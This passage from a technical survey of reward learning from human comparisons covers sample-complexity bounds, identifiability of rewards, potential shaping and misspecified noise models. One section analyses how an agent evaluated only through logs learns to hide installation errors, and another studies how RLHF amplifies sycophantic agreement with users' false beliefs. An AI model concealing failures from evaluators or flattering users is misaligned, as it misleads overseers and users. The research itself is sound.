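√(D_P · HK log N_P) + √(D · K log N),

where D_P and D are the eluder dimensions of the classes for transitions and win probabilities, and N_P and N are the numbers of functions needed to approximate each class closely. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears.

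The factor κ remains, however. For logistic comparisons with d features, the bound on D is of order d(κ/4)² and log N is of order d, so the second term is again of order κd√K. For linear classes, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound except for a factor of √H and logarithms. They concede that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, because the usual step-by-step planning methods do not apply when the judge's answer depends on the whole trajectory.

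### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues asked whether learning from preferences requires special algorithms. They place an interface between the judge and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions and a reference trajectory τ₀ generated by random actions. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the candidates give roughly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that value without querying the judge. Otherwise it has the judge compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the win rate into a reward difference by inverting σ, and then drops the candidates that fit the results badly.

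The reinforcement learning algorithm must tolerate reward errors up to some size g, which most algorithms with guarantees do. It then finds an ε-best policy with exactly as many runs in the environment as it would need with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of order

D²κ²/g²,

up to logarithms, where D is now the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions. The candidates can disagree seriously on only about D trajectories, and each of these takes about Dκ²/g² comparisons.

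So learning from preferences is no harder than learning from rewards if one counts only the runs, but the judge may have to make many more comparisons. When there are finitely many states and the judge compares single state-action pairs, the bounds are H³SA/ε² for the runs and H²S²A²κ²/ε² for the comparisons. For 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for comparisons is about 400 times the bound for runs. If the judge compares whole trajectories, κ also grows exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues also redesigned one algorithm to use comparisons directly, which reduced the dependence on the eluder dimension from cubic to linear in the trajectory case.

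The interface still improves on two approaches that are more obvious. Asking the judge about every trajectory would make the number of comparisons grow with the number of runs. Fitting the whole reward function before training would require data from everywhere a good policy might go, and collecting that data can be harder than solving the original problem.

The result also needs a known link function whose slope has a positive lower bound. Wang and colleagues show that if the link could be either of two functions, or if the judge never makes mistakes, unlimited comparisons may not determine the optimal policy.

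When no reward explains the judge's answers, they look for the von Neumann winner by having two learners compete in separate copies of the environment. If the judge looks only at the final states, the learner whose trajectory wins receives 1 and the other receives 0. This is Sparring applied to policies, but with algorithms whose guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the rewards. The von Neumann winner need not be the policy with the highest expected return. In the example with policies A, B and C, it plays A 41% of the time and B and C 29% each, although B has the highest expected return.

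### When only the total is visible

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives no more information than the two trajectories' returns would. Even a learner that sees the returns can lose something by not seeing the reward at each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that this loss is small in some problems and enormous in others.

The favourable result depends on a quantity called coverability. Choose one fixed distribution over state-action pairs for each step, and find how many times more often some policy could visit a pair than this distribution does. Coverability, C, is the largest such ratio under the best choice of distributions. It is never more than SA, and it can be small even when there are infinitely many states. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the learner describes rewards and values with functions of about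 d parameters. It can then find an ε-best policy from about

CdH³/ε²

trajectories, which is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees every reward. The function classes must contain the true reward and value functions, and must remain adequate after a step of planning. The rewards need no special form, whereas the earlier bounds required a small eluder dimension.

Chen and colleagues prove the same rate for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their learner follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that, and the judge compares the resulting trajectory with one from the reference policy alone. The bound omits a constant that depends on the inverse temperature β. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, β is the reward range in units of the noise, so this constant could grow exponentially with the range.

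The learner has to fit the reward and value functions together, choosing the most optimistic combination consistent with the data. If it fits the reward first and then explores optimistically under that reward, it can get stuck with policies that never produce the data needed to correct the reward, and in the worst case no number of trajectories is enough.

Chen and colleagues get the unfavourable result by constructing problems with only two steps and known dynamics, in which the rewards are simple functions of d features. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² trajectories, but one that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy with probability ¾.

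Such a gap can arise when rewards cancel between steps. Suppose an action is a direction in d-dimensional space, w is an unknown direction, and x is the cosine of the angle between them minus ½. The first step's reward is x + max(0, x) and the second's is −x. Either reward is enough to determine x, and a few well-chosen actions are then enough to determine w. But the total is max(0, x), which is zero unless the action lies within 60 degrees of w. In 100 dimensions, only about one direction in 20 million is that close. Bradley-Terry comparisons of the totals are no more informative than the totals themselves, since anyone who knew both totals could simulate the comparisons.

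This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem. With trajectory comparisons, the eluder dimension of the total reward determines the number of questions for the judge. In this example that dimension is exponentially large, although the eluder dimension of the first step's reward is small.

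## From 2022: which rewards comparisons can tell apart

We couldn't learn the doorway's reward by comparing the delivery robot's two routes in the previous section, because both passed through it. If every route does, the robot can plan just as well without knowing that reward. Skalse and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theory, first circulated in 2022. They assume unlimited data and ask which reward functions it would still fail to distinguish, and whether confusing them would do any harm.

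### Groups of indistinguishable rewards

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in the limit, such as the exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and then no amount of data from that source can separate them. A use of the reward is also a function, g, which might return the set of optimal policies. The data are good enough for the use if

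f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that every group of f lies inside a single group of g.

Suppose the candidate rewards for two options are (1, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5), and the judge has Boltzmann noise with a known β. Comparisons can't tell the first two candidates apart, because the difference is 2 in both, but they can distinguish the third, where the difference is 4. The second option is better in all three cases, so comparisons are enough to choose between the options, but not to decide whether to pay 3.5 for the second, which would be a mistake under (1, 3) and worthwhile under (2, 4).

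The same test can rank data sources. If every group of one source lies inside a group of another, the first source is at least as informative as the second. Sometimes this holds in neither direction, and then combining the two sources gives more information than either alone.

### Potential shaping

The most important way for two rewards to look alike is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, with 0 for terminal states, where an episode ends. Shaping replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

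R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, an agent can go from Start to End directly or through Middle. The potentials are 2 for Start, 10 for Middle and 0 for End.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Middle to End | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Start to End | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |

The original reward function rewards the agent for finishing by way of Middle, while the shaped one rewards it for getting to Middle. Yet shaping lowers the return of both routes by 2, from 9 to 7 for the longer route and from 5 to 3 for the direct one, so the difference is still 4.

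Shaping changes the return of an n-step sequence from s₀ to sₙ by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. For a complete trajectory, the first term vanishes because the last state is terminal or because discounting shrinks the term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every complete trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Adding a constant to every reward is sometimes shaping. If a thermostat runs forever with γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −50. When episodes can end, adding a constant is not shaping, because End must have a potential of 0. It can then change the best policy. Subtracting 5 from all three original rewards above gives the longer route a return of −0.5 and the direct route a return of 0, so the direct route becomes better.

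Comparisons between trajectories with different starting states can reveal some potentials. If an episode could also begin in Middle, its original return would be 10, compared with 9 for the longer route from Start. After shaping, the returns would be 0 from Middle and 7 from Start, reversing the judge's preference. Skalse and colleagues call a potential k-initial if it has the same value k in every starting state, and only shaping with such a potential leaves all comparisons of complete trajectories unchanged. Whether a potential is k-initial does not affect the choice of policy, because a policy does not choose where it starts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) similarly shows that shaping preserves the preference between two distributions over trajectories if they have the same distribution of starting states.

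### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues work out which aspects of the reward function remain undetermined after unlimited comparisons of several kinds. A fragment here is any finite stretch of a trajectory, starting in any state.

| Data | What remains free | Always enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
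| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from the start | k-initial shaping, rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards and impossible transitions; in some environments much more | No |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories from the start | At least k-initial shaping, scale and unreachable transitions | No |

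The proof for noisy comparisons of fragments uses the fact that a fragment may be empty, with a return of 0. If the judge compares the empty fragment with a single transition with reward R, the transition wins with probability σ(βR), so R is the log-odds of winning divided by β. When β = 1, a transition that wins 88% of the time has a reward of about 2.

This is an optimistic idealisation, because nobody shows judges empty clips. If every fragment had exactly one transition, the comparisons would determine the rewards only up to an additive constant, which matters when episodes can end. The theorem also assumes that the judge values a fragment only for the rewards inside it. In the regret-based model of preferences, covered in a later section, the judge also considers where the fragment leaves the agent.

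As the first section explained, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine all returns up to a constant. Two reward functions whose returns differ by a constant must be related by shaping. For any state s that the agent can reach, a given path to s contributes a fixed amount under each reward function, so the two functions' returns from s onwards must also differ by a fixed amount, Φ(s), whatever follows s. The reward of a transition from s to s′ is the return from s onwards minus γ times the return from s′ onwards. Subtracting Φ(s) and Φ(s′) from those respective returns gives the shaping formula.

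The three-state example has three rewards but only two complete trajectories from Start, so comparisons determine only one number, the difference of 4 between the two trajectories' returns. The two remaining degrees of freedom are the potentials of Start and Middle, which don't affect which route is best.

Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. A learner watching an expert with Boltzmann-like noise can recover the reward only up to potential shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is" (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite to much more general state and action spaces, and adds that rewards on transitions the expert never makes are also undetermined. An expert's choices at Start show how much better the longer route is, but not how much of its value comes from the second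 step, which a learner could find out from noisy comparisons of fragments.

### Why mistakes are informative

Error-free comparisons of single transitions give the order of their rewards, and comparisons with the empty fragment show which rewards are positive, negative or zero. Longer fragments reveal more in some environments than in others. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1.9, and γ = 0.9. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. The judge reports a tie, which only rewards in the ratio 1 to 1.9 would produce. In another environment, a single rewarded step leads to a state where nothing more can be gained. Any positive reward for that step would give the same answers. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues list some changes that error-free comparisons cannot detect, but note that the list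 is incomplete in at least some environments.

So an error-free judge can be less informative than one who makes mistakes, as with the parcel deliveries in the first section. For example, three trajectories might have returns of 0, 1 and 4, or of 0, 3 and 4. An even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 2, which is more than the middle trajectory in the first case and less in the second. A judge with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 prefers the middle trajectory to the worst 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Forty comparisons of that pair are enough to identify the right case more than 97% of the time.

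The advantage shrinks as the judge improves. In the first case, with β = 5, it takes about 450 comparisons of the same pair to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake.

This information depends on the learner knowing how mistakes relate to reward differences. For the even gamble, the learner only needs to know that larger gaps lead to fewer mistakes. With returns of 0, 1 and 4, the judge errs in 27% of comparisons between the worst and middle trajectories but in only 5% of those between the middle and best, so the upper gap must be larger and the gamble must be better than the middle trajectory. For many decisions, the learner must know the exact link between mistakes and reward differences. If the gamble had only a 26% chance of the best trajectory, it would be worth 1.04, slightly more than the middle trajectory, but a learner who inferred rewards from the same two error rates using a normal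 link would wrongly prefer the middle trajectory. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and the next section covers what happens when the learner assumes the wrong structure.

The analysis also relies on exact choice probabilities for every pair. Real judges see most pairs at most once, so a reward model must infer the probabilities from similar pairs. The theorems give an upper limit on what any method could learn from such data, but Skalse and colleagues do not establish how close a finite dataset comes to that limit.

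Asking about gambles gives cardinal information without relying on noise. A judge who makes no mistakes would be indifferent between the middle trajectory and a gamble on the best one when the chance of the best is ¼ in the first case and ¾ in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between all such gambles determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, a positive scale factor and unreachable transitions, none of which affects the optimal policy. The learner no longer needs a link function, but the judge must weigh probabilities correctly.

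### One constant per prompt

When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, as in the usual data for language models, adding a constant h(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x doesn't affect the comparisons. The constant can differ between prompts. Adding these constants is potential shaping in a one-step episode, with the prompt as the starting state and Φ(x) = −h(x). The potential need not be k-initial, because no judge compares responses to different prompts.

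The constants do not affect training either. The policy that maximises expected reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting policy π_ref is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding h(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(h(x)/τ), which cancels. If the starting policy gives two responses equal probability and τ = 1, rewards of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) proves both halves of this argument for the Bradley-Terry model and for its extension to rankings of several responses, and *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) includes Thurstone's model.

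*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) makes practical use of the free constant. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

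The constants do matter for comparisons across prompts. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about tax law and 3 to a poem, the scores do not show that the answer is better or that the model that wrote them is worse at poetry. The same network scores both, so it produces some constant for each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine its value. A developer who sends every response with a score below 4 to a human reviewer is therefore relying on constants that the data do not determine. Comparing the average scores of two models on the same prompts is safe, because the constants cancel.

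### When the environment changes

Developers often train a robot in simulation and then use the learned reward in the real world, where actions have slightly different effects. Skalse and colleagues show that this can fail completely if the learner knows only how good each action is on average.

Suppose that in training, pressing a button opens the left or the right door with probability ½ each. Rewards of 10 for the left door and 0 for the right average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10. An expert would behave the same way under both, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish them. If the left door opens 90% of the time in the real world, the averages become 9 and 1. The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, rewards of −126.25 for the left door and 136.25 for the right also average 5 in training, but −100 in the real world.

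The theorem generalises this example. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, even slightly, we can choose any average reward for the new environment and find a reward function that produces it while matching the true one on average in training. The problem affects everything a learner could compute from the average values of actions, including the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-noisy experts.

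Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem if the judge sees which door opened, because the two doors then belong to different trajectories. Such comparisons leave shaping undetermined, but this is harmless under any transition probabilities as long as the discount factor and the terminal states stay the same. They don't constrain the reward for a transition that never occurred in training, such as a third door that opens only in the real world. The original problem would also return if the judge compared actions before seeing their outcomes.

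The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, the learner cannot shift reward from one possible next state to another. But the ambiguity that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes for demonstrations then involves the average potential of the next state. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same in the training environment may alter it in another. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

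### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far the judge has seen everything that affects the return. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who sees only observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which trajectory lies behind them. The evaluator has Boltzmann noise but compares expected returns under this belief:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])).

In one example, a software agent installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If stopping after the drivers is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure −5 − r, where r is the evaluator's dislike of concealment. When a failure is hidden, the log looks as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. If the evaluator believes with probability p that such a log conceals a failure,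 the log seems to be worth −p(5 + r).

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything mistakes this apparent value for the true one. If trying is worthwhile at all, the agent then learns to hide errors whenever p(5 + r) is less than 5. For r = 1, this happens when the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that goes wrong in this way must make the evaluator overestimate its return more than the best policy would, give up some true return to avoid being underestimated, or both.

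Suppose the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and takes them into account. Unlimited comparisons then determine the expected return E[G | o] for every observation, up to one constant. They can't detect a change to G that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, these changes affect the returns themselves, so they can change which policy is best.

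The CUDA example has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks that 10% of these logs come from runs with error-hiding switched on. The average return is 5 if both kinds of successful run have a return of 5, but it is also 5 if the ordinary kind has a return of 0 and the other has a return of 50. A learner that inferred the second pair of returns would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

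In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and a successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long log. The ambiguity disappears here because the return must be a sum of rewards for individual states, and only one solution fits both that requirement and the comparisons. Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. The learner that ignored the evaluator's limited view chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases, and the learner that accounted for it found the best policy in three. One of those three was a version of the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remained, so they attributed that success to luck.

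They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This helps, but evaluators differ in their beliefs, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complex system. The method has so far worked only in examples with few enough states to list them all.

### Choosing for the worst remaining reward

When several rewards fit the data, most methods return one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the developer treats it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose working with the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. The 2026 conference version adds "Problems" to the title. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no, so a data source fails even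 if the rewards it cannot distinguish would lead to almost equally good policies. They also object that the test is hard to carry out for many uses.

Let L(r, x) be the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli choose the decision that minimises

max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

This minimum is the smallest loss that anyone can guarantee from the data. If it is too large, the developer must get more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

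In the earlier example, suppose the learner knows that the worst trajectory returns 0 and the best returns 4, but error-free comparisons show only that the middle one returns some m from 0 to 4. The even gamble has an expected return of 2, so the learner could lose 2 by taking it if m is 4, or by taking the middle trajectory if m is 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the two has an expected return of (2 + m)/2, which is never more than 1 below the better choice. Randomising is therefore the robust decision, although for any particular m other than 2, one of the two options would be better.

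Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return over the feasible set of rewards and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. Each comparison adds a linear constraint on the rewards, which keeps both searches computationally manageable. The data needed to estimate the policies and the environment grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

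They illustrate it with an agent on a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle, worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a simulated person called Alice. Always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, this difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm reports 0.2 with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by 1.64.

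Rob-ReL's guarantee can fail when comparisons are noisy. It treats each comparison as a fact about the true reward, so a single mistaken answer can exclude the true reward from the feasible set. The broader framework allows Boltzmann noise but requires the exact choice probability for each pair.

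## From 2022: the bias from a wrong noise model

The results in the previous section assume that the learner knows how a judge's mistakes relate to reward differences. Real judges make careless mistakes and find some pairs harder than others, so the model the learner fits is nearly always at least slightly wrong. More comparisons do not remove the resulting error, and they make the learner more confident in it. The harm depends on the kind of noise, which pairs the judge compared, and how the learner uses the scores.

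### What the fit converges to

Let w_ab be the fraction of comparisons that are between a and b, p_ab the true probability that the judge prefers a, and q_ab = σ(r(a) − r(b)) the probability under the fitted scores. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood is

Σ w_ab [p_ab log q_ab + (1 − p_ab) log(1 − q_ab)],

summed over pairs. It would be highest if every q_ab equalled p_ab, and it falls short of that maximum by

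Σ w_ab KL(p_ab ‖ q_ab), where KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The maximum does not depend on the scores, so maximising the likelihood means minimising this shortfall, which gives the KL projection. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any distribution of prompts and pairs. They weight each pair by how often it appears in the data, whichever response won.

Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

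Σ_b w_ab q_ab = Σ_b w_ab p_ab.

Each option's fitted win rate, averaged over its comparisons, therefore equals its true win rate. The same balance between actual and predicted wins held for finite data in Zermelo's problem. When the model is wrong, these averages are still correct, and the errors are in the fitted win rates for individual pairs.

### One answer in ten is a coin flip

In one example, a judge compares three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 4, answering at random 10% of the time and otherwise following the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The judge prefers the middle option to the worst 70.8% of the time, the best to the middle 90.7% and the best to the worst 93.4%. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three percentages, because the log-odds for the two neighbouring pairs are 0.89 and 2.28, which add up to 3.17, but the log-odds for the outer pair are 2.65.

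If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0, 0.81 and 2.92. They underestimate the probability that the judge prefers the better option by 1.5 percentage points in each neighbouring pair, and overestimate it by the same amount in the outer pair. The order is right, but the lower gap is 19% too small and the upper gap is 30% too small. A learner using these scores would wrongly choose the middle option over a gamble with a 27% chance of the best option and a 73% chance of the worst. The gamble is truly worth 1.08 and the middle option 1, but the fitted scores put them at 0.79 and 0.81.

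With this judge, the choice of pairs affects which scores the estimates converge to. Under a correct model, they converge to the same scores for any connected comparison graph, and the choice of pairs affects only how fast.

| Pairs that the judge compares | Fitted scores | Chance of the best option at which the gamble equals the middle |
|---|---|---|
| (True rewards) | 0, 1, 4 | 25% |
| All three, equally often | 0, 0.81, 2.92 | 28% |
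| The worst with each of the others | 0, 0.89, 2.65 | 33% |
| The best with each of the others | 0, 0.37, 2.65 | 14% |

In the last design, a learner would accept a gamble with a 20% chance of the best option, which is worth only 0.8. Two teams could question the same judge about the same options, collect unlimited data, and still disagree about which gambles to take.

The bias matters even with limited data. After 100 comparisons of the best option with the worst, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.40, while the bias is 1.35. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.04 but the bias is unchanged, so an ordinary confidence interval excludes the true value by a wide margin.

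### When the model holds

As an earlier section explained, data with independently drawn winners and losers always fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any judge who follows the model, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities. The losers can have any distribution, and weighting each option's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, gives the distribution of the winners. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4 and equally common losers, the best option makes up 93.6% of the winners, the middle one 4.7% and the worst 1.7%. Among pairs of the middle and the worst, the middle one then wins 73% of the time, as the model requires.

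Engineers can apply this criterion to how they collect data, without inspecting a table of probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a dataset where someone produces each winning response by editing the losing one. The two responses are then strongly dependent, and the model may not fit. Dependence is a warning sign but not proof of a misfit. If a Bradley-Terry judge sees only pairs of similar quality, the winner's quality is correlated with the loser's, yet the model still holds. Independence is also hard to test for long texts, although standard tests exist for simpler data.

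To check what the fit recovers when the model fails, Pukdee and colleagues simulated judgments about 16 items, which served as both prompts and responses. They started from a Bradley-Terry judge with known scores r*. For each prompt, they then chose up to 20 triples of responses (a, b, c) and changed the probabilities so that a beat b, b beat c and c beat a more often than before. Each response gains as many wins against one member of its triple as it loses against the other, so its total does not change. By the balance condition above, the projection must still be r*.

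| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, Bradley-Terry judge | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in scores, altered judge | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in probabilities, Bradley-Terry judge | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in probabilities, altered judge | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The scores converged to r* equally well for both judges, and the small difference at the end is within the noise of five runs. The predicted probabilities remained much worse for the altered judge. These results confirm the theorem, but they do not show that the projection is a good reward, because the altered judge has no true scores and Pukdee and colleagues chose the alteration to leave r* unchanged. The projection does not recover the true scores of the coin-flip judge, which does have them.

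### Errors that rescale and errors that bend

Some mistakes about the noise are harmless. A wrong constant β only rescales the rewards, which doesn't change the optimal policy. When training penalizes departures from the starting policy, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight τ, which developers adjust by trial and error anyway.

A wrong link function distorts some reward differences more than others. Random answers compress large differences the most. If the judge instead has normal noise with the link Φ(z), large differences grow the most. A learner who fits the logistic model to single pairs then estimates a difference of 1 as 1.67 and a difference of 4 as 10.4, and no change of β can correct both estimates.

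The fitted order is correct as long as one increasing link applies to every pair and the judge compares all pairs equally often. An option with a higher reward is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has more expected wins in total, and maximum likelihood ranks by total wins. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the coin-flip judge compares four options worth 0, 2, 4 and 5, but only in three pairs: 0 with 2, 2 with 4, and 0 with 5. The option worth 4 gets a score of 3.36, the sum of two fitted gaps of 1.68. The option worth 5 gets only 2.82, because the judge's random answers shrink its single large gap more. The learner therefore ranks these two options in the wrong order, and it can't detect the error from the data, because the model can fit any probabilities on a comparison graph without cycles.

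If β varies from pair to pair, the learned order can be wrong even when the judge compares all pairs equally often. Suppose answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but A is long and technical, so β is only 0.2 in comparisons that involve it. The judge prefers A to B 55% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. B and C are short, and the judge prefers B to C 95% of the time. The fitted scores are 1.43 for B, 1.06 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first, even though the judge usually prefers A to either of the others, because the judge prefers B to C by a much larger margin. The next section covers the many departures from the model that psychologists and economists have documented.

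### Near-certain choices

The learner converts probabilities into score differences with the log-odds, whose slope at p is 1/(p(1 − p)). The slope is 4 at p = 0.5, about 100 at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. Overestimating the probability by half a percentage point raises the inferred difference by 0.02 if the true probability is 0.5, but from 4.60 to 5.29 if it is 0.99.

Such errors also affect predictions for pairs that the judge never saw. Suppose the judge prefers a to b 99% of the time and c to b 99% of the time. The model then predicts that the judge will prefer a to c 50% of the time. Raising the first figure by half a point, to 99.5%, raises that prediction by 17 points, to 67%. If both observed probabilities had been 50%, the same change would have raised the prediction by half a point.

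The curvature constant κ is the largest value of this slope over the allowed range, so it multiplies both the random errors in the sample complexity bounds and the model error here. More comparisons reduce only the random errors.

Even rare random answers can greatly bias the inferred reward difference. A judge who answers at random 1% of the time never prefers either option more than 99.5% of the time, so a learner using the plain model cannot infer a difference above 5.3 from a direct comparison, however large the true one is. Adding random answers to the link, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps if the assumed rate is close to the true one. With a true rate of 10% and a true difference of 4, a learner who assumes 8% infers 3.53 and one who assumes 12% infers 4.95, both closer than the 2.65 inferred with the plain model. For a learner who assumes 14%, no finite difference fits, because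 that model limits the judge to being right less than 93% of the time and the judge is actually right 93.4% of the time.

### Averages that change sign

Decisions often depend on the average reward of a group of responses, and extreme probabilities can determine that average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user states a false belief. If responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward under the starting policy than responses that correct the mistake, weak optimisation makes the model agree more often.

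They prove that one group of responses can win most comparisons against another and still have a lower average score, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For example, suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of the agreeing responses score 1 and the other 10% score −10. The agreeing responses win 66% of the comparisons between the groups, but their average score is −0.1. If the bad ones scored −8, the average would be +0.1. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the bad responses win one in 22,000 comparisons against correcting responses or one in 3,000, and no realistic dataset can establish that directly.

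When the model is wrong, the fit can reverse the sign of the average implied by the judge's own log-odds. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses. Responses a and b agree with the user's mistake, c and d correct it, and the starting policy produces the four with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

| Pair | True probability that the first wins | Fitted probability |
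|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| a and d | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| b and c | 0.356 | 0.47 |
| b and d | 0.980 | 0.58 |

Weighted by how often the policy produces each of these pairs, the true log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 on average, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.066.

The balance condition explains the reversal. Across the two groups, the fit must reproduce the average probability that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. That average is 48.4%, slightly below half, so the fit favors correction. The average log-odds favor agreement only because b beats d 98% of the time, which contributes log-odds of 3.9.

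No true Bradley-Terry reward exists here because the preferences form a cycle. Response b nearly always beats d, d usually beats c (94%), and c usually beats b (64%). The fit therefore hasn't reversed a true difference in reward. The example shows that two reasonable summaries of the same judge's preferences can disagree, and that the learner gets one of them without choosing it.

Shapira and colleagues also bound the damage. If all true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, then

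fitted average gap ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

In the example, δ is 0.02 and ε is about 0.17, so the last term is about 8.8 and the bound is not useful. To guarantee the sign, ε would have to be below 0.0062. With δ = 0.2, an ε of up to 0.05 would be acceptable.

In an experiment with public reward models, agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues caution that they produced the two kinds of response with different instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gap. The scores also cannot show how much of the gap comes from the labellers' preferences and how much from fitting the wrong model to them.

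### Two theorems about small errors

No model of human judgment is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem, both about demonstrations rather than comparisons. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's true and assumed behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between parameters.

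The negative result applies whenever actions are continuous. For any dataset, any assumed model and any positive ε, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, but the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The dataset contains only this demonstrator's most likely actions, so the error does not require an unlucky sample.

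Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an action between 0 and 1 and a reward parameter θ. Under the assumed model, actions near 1 suggest a large θ. The true demonstrator follows this model, except that if θ is below 0.001, the probability density in a tiny interval around 0.99 is a billion times as high. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator still almost never acts there, so the divergence between the two models is negligible. But if a learner observes the action 0.99 and uses the assumed model, it infers that θ is near 1, whereas with the true model it would infer that θ is almost 0.

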